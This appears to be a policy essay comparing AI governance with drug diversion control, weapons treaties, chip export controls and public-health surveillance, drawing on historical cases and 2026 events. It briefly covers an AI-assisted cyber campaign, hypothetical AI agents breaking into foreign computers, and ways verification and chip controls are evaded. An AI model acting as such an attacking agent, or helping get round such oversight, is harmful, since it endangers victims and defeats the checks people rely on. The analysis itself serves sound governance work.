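Reported non-medical use of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. That could have been a coincidence, since many other opioid policies changed at about the same time. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. Non-medical use before 2010 ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, so if the new pill was driving people to heroin, Rhode Island should have suffered more.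 A simplified version of their model is:

D(s,t) = a(s) + g(t) + d(t) × M(s) + error

D is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the state's rate of non-medical OxyContin use before the change. The term a removes lasting differences between states, and g removes anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The term d measures how much worse states with heavier OxyContin use did in each year compared with 2009. This pattern was absent before the change and appeared the year after.

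By their estimate, each percentage-point drop in non-medical use caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. A 40 per cent fall in non-medical use in both states would therefore mean roughly 1.4 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island and 0.3 in Illinois. Extrapolated nationally, the estimate implies that the new pill caused up to 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the increase in heroin deaths largely offset any fall in deaths from other opioids. The results held when the researchers excluded Florida, which was cracking down on clinics that sold prescriptions freely.

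Evans and colleagues used monthly data to date the switch. They tested every possible turning point between 2009 and 2011 and found that the best fit was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids the DEA tracks showed a significant downturn in that quarter, which is evidence against a general change in prescribing.

They conclude that a heroin death replaced every opioid death prevented, but their evidence shows only that they could not rule out one-for-one replacement across the country. They also split the states into four groups, by oxycodone supply and by heroin deaths before 2010. After the change, combined deaths grew more slowly in three of the groups and slightly faster in the fourth, which had plenty of both drugs. So the new pill may have saved lives where heroin was harder to find.

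Other researchers doubt that the pill was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the rise became so much steeper that year. Neither study covers enough years to tell whether fewer people took up opioids in the long run, which was one of the hopes for the new pill.

A regulator that tracked only OxyContin would have counted the 40 per cent fall in its abuse as a success. Refusal training is the closest thing in AI to a crush-resistant pill, and a developer that measured only the abuse of its own model could likewise mistake a fall for success. Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating addiction might work better.

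### The methamphetamine shutdown of 1995

The strongest evidence for controlling ingredients comes from ephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. A change in the law had brought more ephedrine distributors under the DEA's rules and let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for US methamphetamine.

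Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled afterwards and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Few drug policies have had an effect that large, but the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

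The gains also did not reach many third parties, since Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. An investigation by *The Oregonian*, relayed in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, however, reported that crime fell along with addiction in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99, when the authorities interrupted the supply of chemicals. The newspaper also found that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, a closely related decongestant, which would make the trade unusually easy to police. The economists' study deserves more weight on crime because they set out to separate the effect of the shutdown from other trends.

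Producers found other ingredients and suppliers. After the US later restricted pseudoephedrine, traffickers diverted huge amounts of it from Canada. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain it. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but found no evidence that people took less of the drug. Restrictions may also change who supplies it. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised and foreign groups became more involved after similar rules came in.

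Australia had more success against heroin. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* concludes that law enforcement there helped cause a large drop in supply, and that heroin use clearly fell, although some users switched to other drugs. The conditions were exceptional, because Australia is an isolated continent with a small heroin market, a few centralised import networks, and good access to treatment for people who wanted to stop.

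### Counterparts for AI

Most instruments in drug law have a plausible equivalent for AI.

| Drug law | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules | Tiers of access, with the most dangerous abilities open only to vetted users | The same ability can serve attackers and defenders |
| Registration | Identity checks on customers and on firms that host or resell models | Attackers steal accounts and keys |
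| Quotas | Limits on how much each customer can use a model | A downloaded copy has no meter |
| Prescription monitoring | A record, shared among developers, of customers banned for abuse | Privacy, and the risk of blacklisting innocent people |
| Suspicious-order reports | A duty to report suspicious use and cut off the user | Harmful work can look innocent in small pieces |
| Precursor control | Control of advanced chips, or of materials for physical weapons | Chips last for years, and a cyberattack may need no special materials |

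Developers already do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a kind of tiered access, and its warning to the authorities about GTG-1002 resembled a distributor's report of a suspicious order. The CSA requires distributors to send such reports to one place. A similar rule for AI would require less careful developers to look for abuse and could help one developer recognise a customer another had just banned.

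The experience with ARCOS suggests that such a rule should ensure someone analyses the reports after they are collected. It should also let developers learn what their competitors have seen, because an attacker can divide a job among several models, just as a pharmacy could divide its orders among distributors.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use more closely than the DEA can. It can check every request as it arrives, while firms generally have to report to the DEA's ARCOS database only once a quarter, and the database doesn't track pills beyond the pharmacy or clinic. The developer can also close an account within minutes, whereas a pharmacist can't recover pills once a customer has taken them home.

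That advantage disappears once someone else has the model's parameters. The closed system detects diversion by counting. If a distributor receives 10,000 pills and can account for only 9,000, an inspector knows that 1,000 are missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so counting would not reveal the theft. Pills also get used up, and the thief's customers must keep finding more. The 1995 shutdown worked so quickly because laboratories likewise ran short of ephedrine and couldn't make the drug without it. But someone with a copied model can use it thousands of times and pass it on without giving it up, and shutting down the original developer would not interrupt the supply.

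Diversion control can also tolerate some leakage. Each pill can hurt only a few people, so stopping 90 per cent of diverted pills prevents most of the harm if users find no substitute. If a model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, stopping nine out of ten would-be thieves might achieve little, because the tenth can give copies to the others. Drug law's counting methods therefore suit models that stay on their developers' servers, where counting could limit everyday abuse such as fraud. They also suit the physical ingredients of a weapon, which an attacker has to buy again for every attempt, whichever model gave the advice.

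## The case for arms control

The DEA can shut down a drug distributor in Ohio, but no domestic agency has authority over a foreign state's hackers, such as the group behind GTG-1002. Arms control deals with threats from foreign states. Because no authority stands above governments, they negotiate treaties in which each agrees to give up or limit a weapon if the others do the same. Many of these treaties include ways to verify that the parties comply.

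Proposals for AI arms control usually draw on the treaties covering chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These treaties differ widely in how they verify compliance.

### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 member states. Many chemicals that can be used as weapons also have ordinary uses, a difficulty that AI shares. Waterworks purify drinking water with chlorine, which armies used to kill soldiers in 1915. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but not in a barrel bomb. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

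The convention works in five steps.

1. **Declaration.** Each state declares its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It also declares civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The lists run from sarin and mustard gas, of which a country may hold at most one tonne in total, to chemicals such as phosgene that industry uses in bulk.
2. **Destruction.** The state destroys its weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.
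3. **Routine inspection.** OPCW inspectors visit declared civilian plants and compare the records with what they find.
4. **Challenge inspection.** A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere on its territory at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse.
5. **National law.** Each state makes the ban a criminal offence for people under its jurisdiction.

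In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. Governments probably feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of accusing another member and finding nothing.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test of purpose. States may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that fit peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, and many don't. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

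Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The argument had some merit, because a vat that grows vaccine can also grow a weapon, and its owner can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Counting stockpiles also achieves little, because a few cells kept in a freezer are enough to regrow one.

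### Nuclear weapons: counting the material

Counting works much better for plutonium and enriched uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The method resembles the DEA's closed system, with measurements in place of pharmacy records. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

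material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA assumes that a state could make a bomb from 8 kg, and if measurement errors at this plant are usually below 1 kg, inspectors need an explanation for the gap. At a very large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors add seals and cameras.

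The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, though not with certainty. The deadline is short because a state might need only weeks to turn the metal into a weapon, and detection is useful only if it leaves other governments time to act.

Inspectors also can't count material they don't know about. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In response the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though states choose whether to accept it.

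| Treaty | What it restricts | How others check | Closest version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Hostile purposes | Declarations and inspections | A ban on named uses, with inspection of large developers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hostile purposes | Voluntary transparency and complaints | A pledge against misuse, with no inspectors |
| Nuclear safeguards | Diversion of material to weapons | Measurement, seals and cameras | A register of advanced chips and what they run |

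### What the treaties achieved

On 7 July 2023, at a depot in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its chemical stockpile. This eliminated the last of the world's declared chemical weapons, which had held some 72,000 tonnes of agents across eight states. The work finished eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's extended deadline, but it was carried out under international inspection.

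The record on undeclared weapons is much worse. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, so OPCW members voted to give the organisation the power to name perpetrators itself. The OPCW later attributed a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma to the Syrian air force. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, three years after the Douma attack and too late to protect anyone there.

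Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

The Soviet Union broke the biological convention on a far larger scale. It was one of the treaty's three official keepers, yet at about the time the treaty took effect it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no outsiders had the right to inspect the site. The outside world learned most of the truth from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin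 admitted to the programme in 1992.

Inspections probably help, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because many generals already doubted that gas was worth the trouble, which made chemical disarmament easier. The nuclear record is also mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though this is partly due to alliances and cost rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

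### Resolution 1540 and private actors

Treaties bind states, but private groups and individuals can also make weapons or sell the technology for them. In March 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released home-made sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Early in 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network.

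The Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every UN member, including states that never signed the weapons treaties. Governments must not support private actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to try. They must also account for and guard related materials at home, and police their borders and exports.

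A committee collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it can't inspect anyone. Countries with weak police and customs services often have laws but little enforcement.

The existing text arguably covers someone who uses a chatbot to develop a nerve agent, since the ban applies whatever the tools. It doesn't cover cyberattacks. A similar resolution for AI could require every state to criminalise certain misuses and to make data centres vet large customers and DNA suppliers screen orders. This would cover criminals and small groups, which a treaty on state conduct doesn't, and would reduce the number of safe havens. It would need the consent of all five permanent members. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump declared in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist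 regulation" of the technology, so that consent looks unlikely.

### Why AI might need a treaty

AI only partly resembles a weapon. Other states have to count a model that can break into networks as a military asset for its owner, and the GTG-1002 campaign used such a model against roughly 30 targets. But the same model also writes payroll software, so it has more in common with a workforce than with a missile.

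Geography provides a stronger argument for arms control. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the attacker, the developer, the data centre and the victims can all be in different countries, and the victims' government may have no authority over the other three. Such victims didn't use the model and can't vote for anyone who regulates it.

States are also in a race that no single government can easily end. The table uses invented payoffs to show why. Each pair lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

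| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1, when they could have had 3. A treaty can change this if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Let *p* be the chance that B detects A's cheating in time to respond, in which case both race and A gets 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A should keep it if *p* is above one third. If winning the race alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *p* must be above seven ninths, or about 78 per cent.

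The more decisive governments believe a lead in AI to be, the better the verification has to be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, 2025) similarly argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check compliance.

The table assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a government that expects to win the race may not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). That makes restraint unattractive to both.

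### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can't detect a model directly, but training a very large one takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks. The chips come from a handful of factories, and the data centres that house them use a lot of power. Most proposals for AI verification therefore start with hardware, much as the IAEA starts with plutonium.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers how to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some of its methods need no cooperation from the suspected state. Analysts can study satellite images, electricity use and customs records, or listen to whistleblowers. With more cooperation, inspectors could visit data centres and chip factories. With still more, chips could report their location and activity.

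*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further into the engineering. It describes six layers of verification, which are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One layer sits inside the chips. Two more consist of separate monitoring devices, and the remaining three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several of the techniques are easy to explain:

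- **Workload certificates.** Security hardware in a data centre signs a record of the computation it has run, which the owner can't easily forge.
- **Network taps.** Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. A device on the cables can tell whether the traffic fits the declared work.
- **Power sensors.** A chip that is supposed to be idle should not be drawing full power.
- **Partial re-execution.** The developer keeps records of a training run. Inspectors pick random pieces, run them again on a trusted machine and compare the results.

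Re-execution lets inspectors check a run without repeating all of it. If 5 per cent of the pieces are false and inspectors choose 60 at random, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This only works on computation that the developer has recorded. Inspectors would have no records to sample from a run in a secret data centre, which is similar to the problem they faced in Iraq.

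Similar methods could help against misuse after release. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a model's answers to confirm that a company is serving the version it tested and not one without safeguards. But they would learn little about what any particular user intended.

An inspector with enough access to check a model may also be able to steal it. States would therefore want the comparison done inside sealed equipment that both sides had examined. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined government. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for exercises in which red teams try to evade a verification regime. States would be unwise to sign a treaty that relies on these devices before running such exercises.

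### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

States have already banned the hostile use of chlorine, an everyday substance, so AI's widespread use doesn't by itself rule out a weapons treaty, though opponents often argue that it does. But the Chemical Weapons Convention judges purpose largely by the types and quantities of chemicals involved. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of a sarin precursor on a farm has evidence of a weapons purpose, because no farmer needs it. A general-purpose AI model has a plausible civilian use at any size, so an inspector would have much less evidence of what it was for.

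Copying is a bigger problem for the nuclear approach. A stolen kilogram of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the originals in place, so nothing is missing. The DEA's method of counting would fail for the same reason. Chips can be tracked like nuclear material because each chip can be in only one place. A register of chips would show who could train a frontier model, but not who already had a copy of one.

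Even chips may become a less useful measure. Suppose each year better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 625 in four years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. Inspectors could still watch the largest models, but models with the abilities that worried governments when they signed the treaty would fall below its threshold.

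Enforcement is another weak point. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, leaves open how states should respond to confirmed violations. Syria's case suggests that their response depends less on the quality of the evidence than on whether the violator has a powerful ally.

Governments may also misuse AI themselves, and arms control does little to protect people from their own state. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas in war but allows police to use it. An AI treaty could well have similar gaps, with strict rules about attacks on other countries and none about tracking dissidents. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote themselves an exemption, and the leading AI states could do the same.

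### Export controls

A government that can't get a treaty, or doesn't want one, can still try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if, for instance, strong chip controls and very strong security for model parameters preserve the American lead. Those measures would limit what rivals could build, but not what the United States could.

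Export control is how individual countries carry out non-proliferation. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter looks up its product, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies and officials may grant it, attach conditions or refuse. The rules still apply after export, so a buyer in Singapore who resells an American chip may need American permission too.

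Export controls also cover sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, it may need a licence, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. Lawyers call this disclosure a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the engineer's home country. Applying the same rule to a model's parameters would deeply affect AI laboratories, since many of their researchers come from abroad.

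BIS can also act privately, by telling a single company in an "is-informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received one about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, about six weeks before the government published general rules. Another notice in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia expected it to cost up to $5.5 billion. The public heard of these orders because Nvidia had to tell its investors. Such letters are fast, which helps when a dangerous shipment is about to leave. But the public gets no chance to comment, and other firms can't learn from the letter what the government considers too risky.

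Export law generally exempts published information, so it does almost nothing about open-weight models.

### The chip rules at the end of 2026

China can't freely buy the best American chips. The most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

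Buyers have found ways round the rules. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's newest chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. A Chinese company can also rent chips outside China over the internet.

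BIS has tried to close these routes one at a time. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that a sale to a foreign subsidiary needs a licence if the ultimate parent company is headquartered in China (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Officials disagreed about whether the requirement had ever been in doubt.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

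- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies from China and other listed countries.
- The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use.
- Sites that operate as one pool count together, so splitting the chips between linked buildings doesn't help.
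- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences, with some exceptions.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties report it.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would do a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but much less of one to running a copied model or removing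 its safeguards, because both take far less computing power.

The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The cancelled provisions included a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of the most capable closed models. American controls now focus on the hardware used to make models and have no specific category for the models themselves.

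Chip controls do little to protect the victims of misuse. The GTG-1002 operators used Claude through accounts with an American company and needed no advanced chips of their own, and neither would a criminal with a stolen API key. The controls may slow a rival state that wants to build its own frontier model, which could matter a great deal in a war.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

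The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They began a new series in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements together. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI".

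On 10 November Bessent outlined the content. The two sides would share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later Washington published the new chip rule, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Even so, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that they should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

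Bessent said after the talks that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement is weaker than the biological convention, which at least has a written text.

The next round was due on 27 November. No account had appeared by early December, and it's unclear whether the meeting took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to premarket approval than to disarmament.

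The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan, and it has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, years before they agreed to limit their missiles. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the new channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have it cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. It seems better suited to accidents, since a government that has ordered an attack has good reason to keep quiet, though a government might use the channel to deny responsibility for attacks by criminals on its territory.

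Triolo also thinks that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. McGuire doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September summit produced. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that the two militaries were still working on a memorandum even for the more familiar problem of dangerous encounters between their armed forces. Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

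## The case for public-health governance

Treaties and chip licences are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them. Public-health agencies assume that some hazards will get through anyway. They look for harm in a population and try to find its cause and limit the damage, often before they know where the harm came from.

In 1984, health officials in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, helped to end an attack without recognising it as one. People began to fall ill in September after eating in local restaurants. The officials traced most of the cases to salad bars, and the restaurants closed them. In all, 751 people had salmonella poisoning and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Investigators suspected careless food handlers. They learned only a year later that members of a nearby religious commune had contaminated the food as a rehearsal for keeping voters away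 from a county election.

### From one patient to a population

Health departments investigate why more people than usual have the same illness, so they need to know how many people usually have it. Doctors and laboratories therefore report certain diseases routinely, even in weeks with few cases. This is called surveillance. When the numbers are unusual, local officials notify a national authority, which can see whether other towns have the same problem.

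Investigators then interview the sick and compare them with similar people who stayed well. If nearly all the sick ate from a salad bar and few of the healthy did, the salad bar is a likely cause, even if nobody has found the germ in the lettuce. To contain an outbreak, officials may close a restaurant, isolate patients, trace the people they met or vaccinate those at risk. Hospitals need enough beds, staff and medicines for the people who fall ill despite these measures.

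Public-health governance does not require victims to have bought or agreed to anything, so it is better suited than drug approval to protecting third parties.

### The duty to notify

An outbreak in one country can become every country's problem, so governments have agreed on rules for warning each other. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which date in their current form from 2005, bind more than 190 countries. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of a worrying event, using four questions:

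1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The WHO's director-general then takes expert advice and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

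A government can apply the test before it knows what the disease is or who caused it. The regulations cover disease of any origin, so a government can't withhold information about a suspected attack on the ground that it is a police matter. The WHO may also act on press reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask the government concerned to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

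In June 2024 the members agreed on amendments. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, these add a higher warning level called a pandemic emergency, a principle of solidarity and equity, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries with weak health systems. Amendments to the IHR don't need ratification. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that they bind every member that doesn't reject them or enter a reservation in time. The deadline was 19 July 2025, and the amendments took effect two months later. The UK adopted all of them, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament. The United States rejected them, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

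The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, goes further on prevention and sharing vaccines, but it is not yet in force. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on access to pathogens (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return they would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

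Countries have struggled to connect the two halves of that bargain. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want users to be able to download the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries would then be unable to tell which companies owed them anything. After another round of talks in November, member states aim to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

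### The epidemic threshold

Health authorities can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27.

Now suppose that a share *p* of the population is immune and that people mix evenly, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Each infected person still has enough contact to infect three people, but a share *p* of those contacts come to nothing. The number of new infections per case falls to

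R = 3 × (1 − *p*)

The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1, which happens when *p* is above two-thirds. For any disease, the threshold is 1 − 1/R₀.

At 70 per cent immunity, R is 0.9, and one imported case leads to an average of ten cases in total, 1/(1 − 0.9), before the chain dies out. At 60 per cent, R is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. A baby too young for the vaccine is much safer in the first population, although the baby's own immunity is the same in both. The vaccine also has to work well. If it prevents 90 per cent of infections, about 74 per cent of people must take it to stop outbreaks from growing. If it prevents only 60 per cent, R is still 1.2 even if everyone takes it.

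The obvious counterpart in computing is a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. A patch that closes the security hole a worm uses works like a vaccine. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. If, without the patch, each infected machine had passed the worm to three others before somebody disconnected it, patching just over two-thirds of machines would have been enough to make the outbreak die out.

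Worms can spread much faster than that, though. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. In its early phase each copy tried about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. There are some 4.3 billion addresses of the kind it used, so each copy hit a vulnerable machine about once every 14 seconds:

4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 per second

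If each infected machine had stayed online for an hour, that pace would have given an R₀ of about 250, and owners would have had to patch 99.6 per cent of the vulnerable machines in advance. Cutting off each infected machine after 30 seconds would have lowered R₀ to about 2.1, and patching just over half would have been enough. Isolation matters at least as much as immunization here, but no official can order it in 30 seconds, so network equipment would have to do it automatically.

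The assumption of even mixing also fits computer networks poorly. A hospital may have hundreds of old machines on one internal network, all with the same vulnerability, so a worm can spread through it even if most of the country has patched. And the threshold is irrelevant to an attack that doesn't spread by itself. The GTG-1002 operators chose their targets. If 29 of 30 companies have patched, the others' patches don't protect the thirtieth, and the attackers break into that one.

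### Harm from a source nobody controls

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, infected more than 8,000 people in 2002–03 and killed nearly 800. Doctors had no vaccine or proven treatment, and no one had control of the virus's animal source. But patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them and officials could trace their contacts. By July 2003 the virus had stopped spreading between people.

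Supporters of a public-health approach to AI can make a similar argument. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and no foreign regulator can inspect a state's own hacking tools. But an attack has to reach victims, and its effects on them are often visible. For example, patients arrive with the same symptoms, or a hospital's files become unreadable. Someone who notices early can warn others, whichever model the attacker used. The authorities don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous the model is, the question that causes so much trouble for premarket approval.

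Money spent this way is also useful if no attack happens. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, wants more funding for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Both would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

SARS is a favourable example. In most countries, the same measures failed to contain COVID-19, which people could pass on before they had symptoms. How well a health system can limit harm depends on how early the harm becomes visible, and an attacker can partly control that.

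### Counting AI incidents

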